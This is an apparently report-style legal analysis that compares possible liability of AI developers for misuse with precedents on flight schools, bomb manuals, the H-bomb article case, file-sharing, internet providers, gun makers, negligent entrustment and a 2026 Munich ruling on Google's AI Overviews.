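The flight school is also the better comparison because it deals with its students over weeks. In August 2001, immigration officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after reports of suspicious behaviour at his flight school. A shop that sold him a pocket knife would have had nothing to report. A company that runs a model on its own servers is in a similar position to the school, while one that has released the weights is more like the publisher of the operating manual. Hardly anyone thinks flight schools should have paid damages for the attacks, which is a good argument against strict liability but does not excuse a school that ignores an alarming student.

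An attack with box cutters also needs people to carry it out. The 11 September plot took nineteen men, each of whom had to get through a checkpoint and be willing to die, and every extra recruit increased the risk of discovery. By contrast, a developer can serve millions of users with one AI model, and a single user can run many copies of a program the model has written. This difference matters most for cyberattacks, where software can do nearly all of the work. It matters less for chemical weapons, because somebody still has to buy the ingredients and handle them without being poisoned.

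Critics can fairly reply that society can also harden the targets of AI misuse. Software companies can fix the flaws that attackers exploit, and one update can protect every customer who installs it. Howard's proposal for tighter security at chemical laboratories takes the same approach. Unlike a duty on American developers, hardening also protects against attackers who never used AI, or who used a model from a country that ignores American law.

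Cockpit doors, however, were unusually easy to harden. Airliners are few and expensive, and a handful of companies build them to standards that regulators already enforce. Water companies, hospitals and small businesses run thousands of different computer systems, some too old to update. A biological weapon targets people's bodies, and a vaccine against a new disease takes time to develop and distribute.

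Hardening also requires somebody to foresee the attack. The FAA had considered suicide hijackings, but it worried mainly about bombs and told airlines it had no sign of any group considering such a hijacking. The Commission thought even a hardened door would have made little difference under the old doctrine, because crews would have opened it. When officials discussed reinforced doors in early 2001, the head of the security committee at the pilots' union said he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. Airlines needed both the new doctrine and the new door, and they adopted them only after the attacks.

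The same problem affects rules for suppliers. A developer that has to test its model for dangerous uses may overlook the one that matters, as the FAA did. But the developer can experiment on the model before anyone else has it, and it knows more about the model than the hospital or water company that would have to defend itself.

Someone also has to pay for the defences. At the 2013 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Hudson, put the TSA's spending at $65 billion over ten years. The makers of box cutters had added almost nothing to the danger, so this spending was not a reason to charge them. If a frontier model added a great deal to the danger of an attack, it would be harder to justify leaving potential victims to pay the whole cost of defence.

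## Libraries, bomb manuals and secret weapons knowledge

American courts treat suppliers of objects, such as hardware shops, very differently from suppliers of information, such as libraries. The manufacturer of a defective power tool may have to pay an injured user even if it took every possible care, while a publisher usually owes nothing when a mistake in a book injures a reader. The law is stricter with people who intentionally or knowingly help a criminal, and strictest about the design of nuclear weapons.

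### The mushroom guide

In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms they had identified with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book gave misleading information about the deadliest species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the readers in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

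The court distinguished the physical book from its contents. Product liability law, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, deals with tangible things, so paper and print may be a product but ideas and expression are not. Society accepts that strict liability for objects may discourage some inventions, but the judges were much more worried that strict liability for words would stop people from sharing ideas. They repeated a New York court's question about whether any author would risk writing on how to cut trees or keep bees.

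The readers suggested limiting the rule to books that teach an inherently dangerous physical activity, but the court did not believe judges could draw that line. It took the comparison with aeronautical charts more seriously, because several courts had already held that charts were products. It answered that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a compass. The judges added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product, which bears on whether a chatbot's answer is speech or a product.

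The negligence claim also failed. A publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books unless it takes on that duty, as Good Housekeeping magazine did when it put its guarantee seal on a product. The court also declined to require a warning, because the publisher would have had to investigate the text to know what to warn about.

*Winter* helps critics of AI liability more than their comparisons with hammers do, because the court refused to impose a duty of reasonable care for the contents of books. A toolmaker does owe that duty, even if it seldom requires much. But the case was about false information that hurt the people who relied on it. Information that enables harm to others is usually correct, and the victims have typically never seen it, so they can't protect themselves the way a careful mushroom picker can by consulting a second guide.

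### A manual for murder

In 1993, James Perry murdered three people on behalf of a man who was the ex-husband of one victim and the father of another, a quadriplegic child. Perry had prepared with *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual on contract killing that he ordered from its publisher, Paladin Enterprises. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

According to the Department of Justice's report on bomb manuals (1997), Paladin conceded for the purposes of its motion that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders, and had known that they would. It had also marketed the book to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who merely fantasise about crime. Its only contact with Perry was selling him two books, and it did not know that he planned to kill anyone. Paladin argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's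 guarantee of free speech, protected the book regardless.

The trial judge agreed. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court had ruled that the government may punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The press-freedom group RCFP reported that Perry committed the murders a year after buying the book and that the judge found no "call to action" in it.

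An appeals court reversed the decision in 1997 in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). The judges held that *Hit Man* gave step-by-step instructions rather than the abstract advocacy that *Brandenburg* protects, and that selling to a wide audience does not by itself protect a publisher who intends to assist crime. The ruling allowed the families' case to proceed but did not hold Paladin liable.

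The court limited its ruling. It accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes protect a publisher who could foresee misuse, or even knew it was possible, since people might otherwise be afraid to publish innocent and useful material. Media companies had warned that they would face a lawsuit whenever somebody copied a crime from a film. The judges disagreed because a film-maker does not intend to help a copycat, who misuses the film, whereas Perry had used *Hit Man* exactly as Paladin intended.

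Because of Paladin's concession, *Rice* is a poor guide to most disputes about AI. A developer that forbids violent uses in its terms of service, and trains its model to refuse them, has good evidence that it did not intend to help a murderer. But the ruling does reject the simple defence that someone who supplied only information can never be liable for a crime.

### The search of the Library of Congress

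Congress ordered the Justice Department's report after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours of the attack, someone posted instructions online for a bomb of the same type. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching how to make explosives if the teacher intended the lesson to be used for a crime or knew that it probably would be. The Senate approved the ban, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from the final bill and asked for a study instead.

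Much of what the department found would support critics of AI rules. A cursory search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications substantially devoted to making bombs and similar weapons, and any visitor could read and copy them. Ordinary manuals for soldiers, road builders and farmers contained equally useful information. One website offered more than 110 texts. A suspect in Kansas admitted copying his device from a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a murderer, and another bomber had consulted manuals available in a police academy's library.

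Criminals were clearly reading this material. Investigators had recovered instructions from the internet in at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996. Members of a tax-protest group in Minnesota had learned to make a lethal poison from a mail-order pamphlet. But the department had only case files, so it could not determine the marginal risk, or how many of these people would have failed without the instructions. Bombings in the United States had increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, and the department had no data on what share of the increase, if any, came from easier access to instructions.

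The department concluded that a general ban on publishing such instructions would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Anyone who publishes them can foresee that some reader will misuse them, but so can the editors of an encyclopaedia. Banning one manual would also achieve little while the same information remained available elsewhere. The department used similar reasoning to justify printing the titles of many manuals in its own report. It had considered whether this would help bombers and decided they could find the manuals anyway.

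But public availability does not protect someone who deliberately helps a criminal. In the department's example, a professor of architecture may give students the blueprint of a bank. If he gives it to robbers to help them rob the bank, and they do, he is their accomplice, even if he copied it from a textbook or a newspaper. The public-information exclusions in AI bills, by contrast, depend only on where else people could have found the information.

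### Intent or knowledge

Congress passed a revised version of Feinstein's proposal in 1999 as part of a bill for the relief of a company, Kerr-McGee. The resulting statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), is still in the federal code, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842*. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes the statute's two crimes. Both concern teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and carry up to 20 years in prison.

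- A person commits the first crime by supplying the information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence.
- A person commits the second by supplying it to someone while knowing that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

A person can commit the second crime without wishing to do harm. Joe Biden, then a senator, had in mind a seller whose customer openly says that he wants the manual to commit a crime. The Department of Justice took the free-speech problem seriously, quoting law professor Kent Greenawalt's warning that people might keep quiet whenever they saw a modest chance of criminal use. But it thought a narrow law would survive a constitutional challenge, because the seller would only have to turn away that customer and could still sell to everyone else. It was less sure about punishing sellers who merely had "reasonable cause to believe" that a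 customer was planning a crime, because a publisher who knew of a few suspicious readers might stop publishing altogether. Congress required actual knowledge of the customer's intent.

Section 842(p) does not exempt librarians. A librarian who lends an explosives manual to a stranger commits no crime, even though some borrower somewhere may misuse such a book, but probably does commit one if the borrower has said he wants to blow up an office. The law is therefore an enabling-harm standard that already applies to librarians, and few people would call it absurd. The library argument works only against stricter standards that hold a supplier responsible for readers whose plans it does not know.

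Applying the statute to a chatbot would be harder. A user might tell the model what he plans to do without any employee of the company reading the conversation. The senators who debated the law were thinking of authors, teachers and booksellers, who hear what people tell them. A court would have to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. If it does not, the company could avoid liability under this law by not reading conversations, and a duty to monitor them would have to come from some other rule.

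### Britain's rule for readers

British law also makes it a crime, under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The prosecution does not have to show that the holder was planning an attack or wanted one to happen. The accused can avoid conviction by showing a reasonable excuse.

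The *Terrorism Act 2000* originally set a maximum sentence of ten years for this offence and gave no examples of a reasonable excuse. Changes that took effect in 2019 raised the maximum to 15 years and extended the offence to viewing such material online, even if the viewer saves nothing. They also listed three reasonable excuses, which are working as a journalist, doing academic research, and neither knowing nor having reason to believe that a document contained such information. Courts can accept other excuses too.

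The list of excuses does not mention libraries. A library that keeps a military explosives manual possesses it in the ordinary sense, so it would have to rely on academic research or persuade a court that running a library is itself a reasonable excuse. A university library should have little difficulty with either. A reader who looks up the manual out of curiosity is in a weaker position, because none of the listed excuses fits him. Researchers who test AI models for dangerous answers also collect such material. Those at universities can point to academic research, while employees of a private company might first have to argue that their testing counts as academic.

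Section 58 regulates users, which is what many critics of AI liability say the law should do. Punishing a terrorist after the attack comes too late for the victims, so Parliament chose to intervene when he reads the instructions. The drawback is that at that stage he looks much like a novelist or a curious teenager. American law leaves curious readers alone, but the authorities have to wait for better evidence of a crime. Neither country has found a rule that stops dangerous readers early without also burdening harmless ones.

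### The hydrogen bomb article

For nuclear weapons, American law restricts the information itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The Department of Energy believes this definition can cover even the work of private citizens who have never seen a secret document. It is illegal to disclose restricted data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. This is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that section 842(p) requires. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

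In 1979, the government used these powers against The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for it on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and the magazine said everything in it was already public. According to the federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy in February and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

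On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against publishing the disputed passages. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, as well as facts from scattered public sources. The government had also argued more broadly that it could classify public information which someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" into something dangerous. Warren gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and to his need to ask the right questions or make the right guesses.

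Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work. He did not think it would let anybody build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. Only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the knowledge was harder to get than the magazine claimed. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but a later court could correct the mistake, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

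Experts for the defence thought that the secret was much easier to work out. An affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of documents from the case, says that the basic idea took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. Other experts for the magazine wrote that many competent scientists might be able to infer it from public documents. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told the public radio network MPR (1979) that Joe Manning, a reporter for the Milwaukee Sentinel, had then spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The court's order prevented Knoll from saying whether Manning's article was correct.

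The defence had found stronger evidence in two reports that a declassification mistake had left for several years on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's nuclear weapons laboratory. The government agreed that one of them revealed all three key concepts. In June, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the injunction. Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports into the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them. He dismissed the newspaper article as speculation, reasoning that mentioning many ideas that might matter is very different from specifying the three key concepts.

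The case ended after another newspaper, the Press Connection, also based in Madison, published a letter on 16 September in which Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, disclosed restricted data. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reports that the Justice Department dropped the case the next day, along with its efforts against a student newspaper in Berkeley. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine noted that the court record contained more than 25 publications and broadcasts with at least part of the supposed secret. The Progressive printed Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The appeal ended without a decision on whether Warren had been right, so the precedent is only a trial judge's preliminary ruling.

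### Putting public facts together

The case shows that a collection of public facts can be more dangerous than the same facts scattered across a library, because it saves the reader the work of finding them, discarding the errors and noticing how they fit together. It helps most when the reader could not have done that work himself.

The size of this danger depends on what else the weapon requires. A government with good physicists could probably have repeated Morland's work, and one without an advanced industry could not have used it. In 1997, the Department of Justice knew of no nuclear explosion produced from published instructions. If a weapon needs only cheap equipment and ordinary ingredients, knowledge is a larger part of the difficulty, so assembled instructions add more to the danger.

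Warren's point about skill applies more directly to frontier models than to magazines. A capable model can find, select and explain facts for a user who does not know which questions to ask, and do so for a different weapon each time. Applying a public-information exclusion to each fact separately would not account for this help, because every fact in a dangerous answer might already be in print.

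But textbooks, review articles and encyclopaedias also assemble public facts. A law against all such assembly would fully justify the library objection. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this by covering one narrow subject where the worst outcome is catastrophic, and even under that Act the injunction lasted less than six months. In a brief that impressed Warren, the Federation of American Scientists expected similar conflicts over other technologies. It suggested that recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genes from different organisms, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public urgently needed to discuss.

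## Video recorders, websites, guns and internet providers in court

A company that sells video recorders, guns or internet connections can be certain that some of its many customers will break the law. American courts have repeatedly refused to hold such companies liable merely for knowing this. They do hold a supplier liable if it encourages or joins in a wrong, and sometimes if it carelessly gives something dangerous to a person who is plainly unfit to have it.

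### Copying films and songs

In 1976, the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a machine that recorded television programmes on tape. They wanted to hold Sony and its retailers liable for customers who copied programmes without permission. An appeals court sided with the studios, partly because it thought unlawful copying was the machine's main use. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* It held that selling copying equipment to the public does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme at home to watch later was such a use, because some copyright owners were happy to allow it and the majority thought it was legal even without the owner's permission.

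The word "capable" means that lawful uses do not have to outnumber unlawful ones for a supplier to pass the test. That is a lower standard than Ng implied when he stressed that the good uses of AI vastly outnumber the bad. The test also concerns only the product, so a company could pass while urging its customers to break the law.

Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but people mostly wanted it for free music and films. The companies advertised to users of an earlier service known for piracy, built no filters, and earned more the more people used the software. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. Lawyers call this inducement. The lack of filters alone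 would not have made the companies liable. Under this rule, two companies could sell identical software and only one of them be liable, because of how it advertised.

Neither case settled whether a supplier is liable when it knows which customers are breaking the law but does not encourage them. Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, was in that position. Record companies hired a firm to trace illegal music sharing to particular connections, and in about two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox sent warnings, suspended some accounts, and could end service after 13 notices. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but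 agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement, because it had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), decided on 25 March, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider. Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) observed in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemed to reject an older standard under which knowledge plus a material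 contribution was sufficient.

Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought Cox should win for a narrower reason. Cox knew which connection someone had used but not who the person was. It could have been anyone in the house, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She objected that under the majority's rule a provider could, without being liable, sell a connection to a customer who says the town's other provider dropped him after years of piracy.

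A bookseller who sold an explosives manual to a customer that open about his plans would risk prison under section 842(p), while the internet provider would not even owe damages. Two things explain most of the difference. Congress explicitly wrote the explosives rule into law, whereas the Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement. The intended harm is also more serious in the bookseller's case, because his customer plans to hurt people and the internet provider's customer wants free music.

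### Terrorist posts and trafficked guns

When the harm is violence, victims often accuse the supplier of aiding and abetting, which means deliberately helping someone else commit a wrong. Under the usual formula, which Judge Learned Hand gave in 1938, the helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

An ordinary seller can meet this test. Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy, supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. Direct Sales gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that doctors who broke the law were buying from it. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction.

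The social media companies in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) had done much less. On 1 January 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that their recommendation algorithms helped its posts reach users.

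The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They accepted that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities, but not that the companies had knowingly given substantial help with the attack. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other, but here both were weak. The companies had treated ISIS like their other users, and their algorithms matched any content with whoever was likely to view it. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms.

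The Court also used an argument very like the one about libraries. It pointed out that criminals use mobile phones and e-mail too, and that people don't generally blame the phone company for a drug deal. If knowing about wrongdoers and failing to stop them were enough for liability, any communications provider would be liable for any wrong its customers committed. Critics of AI liability can therefore cite a unanimous Supreme Court for this kind of argument, at least against treating suppliers as accomplices.

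The appeals court had concentrated on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS. The justices called this a mistake, because the proper question was whether the companies had culpably taken part. Marginal risk, which matters so much in the debate about AI, therefore matters little in the law of aiding and abetting. The justices did allow that a company might sell "such dangerous wares" that supplying them to a terrorist group would count as aiding a foreseeable attack. They compared this with the morphine case but did not list any such wares.

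Lower courts have since applied the test to suppliers even further from the violence. The Second Circuit (2025) dismissed a claim against a bank that had served two fertiliser companies. Smugglers had taken the companies' fertiliser into Afghanistan for use in bombs. A suit against 21 drug and medical-device companies, over payments that allegedly reached an Iraqi militia, has lasted longer. The D.C. Circuit (2026) had to reconsider its earlier ruling for the victims in light of *Taamneh*, and in August 2026 the companies asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They say they were supplying medical goods to Iraq's health ministry at the US government's request (AstraZeneca, 2026).

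Guns are a harder test of the same principles, since they are made to be dangerous. Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, yet its drug cartels are heavily armed. The Mexican government says that up to 90 percent of the guns recovered at crime scenes there came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American gun manufacturers, claiming that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, refused to restrict bulk sales or sales from dealers' homes, and courted the cartels with products such as a pistol named "El Jefe" (the boss).

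Mexico lost its suit against American gun manufacturers unanimously in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Elena Kagan's opinion accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But the manufacturers sell to wholesalers, who sell to the dealers, and Mexico had not identified the dishonest dealers or given good reason to think that the manufacturers could. Nor did it allege that the manufacturers had given those dealers special treatment, as Direct Sales did for Tate. Mexico also cited pistols with Spanish names, but the Court said these might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. The remaining allegations showed only indifference, and an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice by knowing that some of his customers will misuse his goods.

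### Two laws that protect suppliers

Congress has given two industries more protection than these tests provide. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Reason's *Supreme Court Swats Down Attempts To Hold Twitter, Google Financially Liable* notes that many people had expected the dispute over terrorist posts to test the limits of this law, but the justices decided it on other grounds.

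Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York court ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The court had held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards, which made it more like a newspaper than a library. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that incentive, and courts have applied it even where a company knew about a harmful post and left it up.

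The protection has several exceptions. It does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law (which is why the record companies could sue Cox) or communications privacy law. In 2018, Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking cases. A service also has no protection for information it helped to create, and it may have none for its own design. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a feature that displayed a user's speed. They alleged the feature had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The claim did not depend on what anybody had posted. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as its developer's own information is a question for the suits over AI output.

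Gun companies have the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. It bars most civil suits against makers and sellers over the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun by someone else. Victims can still sue in these situations:

- A seller supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it dangerously, or broke a safety law in a way that counts as negligence.
- A maker or seller knowingly broke a statute on the sale or marketing of guns, and this was a proximate cause of the harm. Mexico relied on this exception.
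- A defect in the gun caused the injury, unless somebody fired it in a deliberate criminal act.
- The company broke a contract or warranty.
- A court has convicted the supplier of transferring a gun while knowing that someone would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime.

The Act also leaves the US attorney general free to enforce federal gun laws.

After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, victims' families sued Remington, the maker of his rifle. They argued that its advertising had promoted the rifle for violent attacks, in violation of Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's highest court let that claim proceed under the statutory exception in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. As in Grokster, the plaintiffs' best argument was about how the company had advertised its product.

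Congress passed the 2005 Act because cities and victims were suing gun makers for negligence, with mixed results. New York's highest court rejected such a claim in 2001, while Ohio's let Cincinnati's suit go ahead the following year. Makers of hammers and box cutters have never needed a statute to protect them from such suits. Ordinary negligence law evidently distinguishes between tools, and gun makers had reason to worry that it would hold them liable.

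### Keys for a drunk driver

A supplier can be liable for negligence without wanting the harm or joining in it. Suppose a man lends his car to a visibly drunk friend, who then hits a cyclist. The owner did not want anyone hurt, so he is not an accomplice, but in most American states the cyclist could sue him for negligent entrustment. Under the Restatement of Torts, a person is liable for supplying a thing to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way.

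A dealer who sells a thousand cars a year can be just as sure that some of his customers will one day drive drunk. But he does not know which ones, and he could do little about it, since a breath test at the time of sale would not show who will drive drunk later. The man at the party knew the danger from one particular driver that evening, and he only had to keep his keys to prevent it.

The duty applies to selling a car as well as lending one. In *Vince v. Wilson*, which Vermont's highest court decided in 1989, a woman had paid for a car for her grandnephew, who had no licence and had failed the driving test several times. There was evidence that the dealership knew this too. The court held that a jury could find both her and the dealership liable for the crash he caused. As Ramakrishnan noted, a dealer has no duty to ask customers for their licences, but it cannot ignore what it already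 knows. The duty also applies to selling guns. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Florida upheld a woman's right to sue Kmart, which had sold a rifle to her former boyfriend when he was so drunk that a clerk had to help him with the form. He then shot her, leaving her paralysed.

The law professor Robert Rabin, in *Enabling Torts* (1999), grouped negligent entrustment with other cases in which a defendant carelessly gives a third party the means or opportunity to do harm. They include suits against people who leave their keys in an unattended car and bars that keep serving a drunk customer. Under the Restatement, a third party's misconduct does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that misconduct is what made the defendant careless. This is an exception to the traditional rule that a deliberate wrongdoer breaks the chain of causation.

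Two California cases about unsecured vehicles parallel the argument over box cutters and AI. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a thief took a car whose owner had left the key in the ignition, and injured a motorcyclist. The California Supreme Court held that the owner had no duty to protect other road users from a thief's bad driving. *Richardson v. Ham*, a year later, concerned a bulldozer that a construction company had left unlocked overnight on a hilltop. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it, and jumped off. It rolled downhill, crossed a road, went through a house and injured the people inside. This time the court imposed a duty of reasonable care, because a runaway bulldozer is extremely dangerous and the company could foresee that people would meddle with it.

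The judges did not think this obliged them to impose the same duty on everyone who parks a car. They distinguished the two machines by how much damage each could do in the wrong hands and how likely somebody was to try. A critic who says a duty on frontier models must extend to box cutters would have to explain why the duty in *Richardson* did not extend to family cars.

### How far this carries over to AI

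A general-purpose model would easily pass the Betamax test because it has many substantial lawful uses, but a model trained and sold only for breaking into computers would fail. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* (2026) predicts that the *Cox* ruling will have implications for generative AI services, and a developer sued over a user's copyright infringement would cite it. But the majority was interpreting the Copyright Act, and its opinion does not decide whether a developer owes reasonable care to people whom a user poisons.

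Accomplice liability would be hard to establish against the large developers. They deal with most users at arm's length and, unlike the publisher of *Hit Man*, forbid violent uses. The comparison with social media is imperfect because the Court stressed that the platforms merely transmitted what other people had written, whereas a model writes its own answers. That is more help than ISIS got from a recommendation algorithm, but it does not show that anyone at the company wanted the user to succeed.

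A company's position changes if it finds out about a particular user. Cox knew only that someone had used a certain connection to share music. If a developer's staff read a conversation in which a user describes a planned attack, and they leave the account open, they know far more than Cox did. Sotomayor's opinion gives the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. On her reading of the common law, a court could treat that person as having intended to help, even if he wished nobody harm. Staff will seldom be that certain about a user, but negligent entrustment requires much less certainty.

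Victims would still have trouble using negligent entrustment. The leading cases involve cars, guns and other physical things. A court might decline to treat access to a model as something a company "supplies", much as the Ninth Circuit declined to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product. As under section 842(p), a company might also be safer if it did not read conversations, unless judges found that a reasonable developer would have read them.

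The developer of an open-weight model usually does not know who its users are, so it resembles the car dealer more than the man at the party. *Richardson* is the better precedent for the victims here, since the construction company had never met the young men either. The comparison works well for stolen weights, because a developer that left a dangerous model poorly secured would be in much the same position as the owner of the bulldozer. It works less well when the developer publishes the weights on purpose. The construction company could have locked its machine without inconveniencing anyone who had a right to use it, but a developer cannot keep published weights from criminals without keeping them from everybody else. A court would have to count that loss when deciding what care was reasonable.

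### Duties that a legislature sets in advance

In *Sony*, *Grokster*, *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox*, the plaintiffs wanted the courts to hold a supplier responsible for wrongs that users had already committed. The state could enforce a duty to test AI before release without proving that the developer took part in a crime.

The justices have several times pointed to legislatures as the proper source of such duties. In *Taamneh*, they noted that the family could not identify any duty to remove customers who misuse a communications service, and that legislatures wanting one had apparently imposed it by statute. In the Mexican case, Jackson wrote separately that Congress had left gun makers open to liability for breaking duties that "the People, rather than the courts" had chosen. She faulted Mexico for attacking practices that legislatures had declined to ban. One of Mexico's demands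 was a limit on bulk sales. Britain's new duty on retailers to report bulk sales of blades addresses the same concern without requiring proof that a shop was an accomplice. New York also legislated in 2021, requiring the gun industry to use reasonable controls to prevent unlawful sales and possession.

So the Supreme Court's refusal to treat Twitter or Smith & Wesson as an accomplice is weak evidence against a safety duty for AI developers. Critics can fairly reply that Congress mostly protected online services and gun makers when it legislated on them, and that it can do the same for AI. But Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's words, and both it and the gun law kept exceptions for some of a company's own misconduct.

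Anyone drafting such a duty would also have to specify the penalty. The Court added in *Taamneh* that even if the platforms had owed a duty to remove ISIS, breaking it would not have made them accomplices to the attack. Skipping a required test would not make a developer an accomplice either, and victims could not assume that it entitled them to damages. The Constitution also limits what legislatures can require. The same footnote that mentions statutory duties cites a 1997 case in which the Court struck down parts of one such duty for violating free speech. A duty to test a model or secure its weights would probably face fewer such problems than a duty to suppress particular answers.

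*Cox* also shows a risk in offering companies immunity in exchange for good behaviour. In 1998, Congress protected internet providers from some copyright claims if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. After the ruling, as Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing, a provider is not liable merely for knowing that its customers infringe, so it has little reason to qualify for the protection. The majority replied that the 1998 law created only defences and never made providers liable. A legislature that promised AI developers immunity for careful testing could have the same problem, because immunity only helps a company that could otherwise be held liable.

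## Chatbot answers compared with search results in court

Comparing a chatbot to the web assumes that a chatbot passes on what other people have written, like a website or search engine. Section 230 protects websites because they pass on other people's writing. In 2025 and 2026, courts in Germany and the United States began to decide whether the assumption holds for text that a model generates. Most of the cases concerned false statements or harm to the users themselves, so they are only indirectly relevant to cases where a chatbot helps someone carry out an attack.

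### Google's AI summaries in Munich

In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted the suggestion, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a model writes from the search results. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed typical features of the fraud and steps readers could take in response. The model had confused the publisher with other companies. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

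The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Three weeks later Google asked for more information, and the two companies went to court. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

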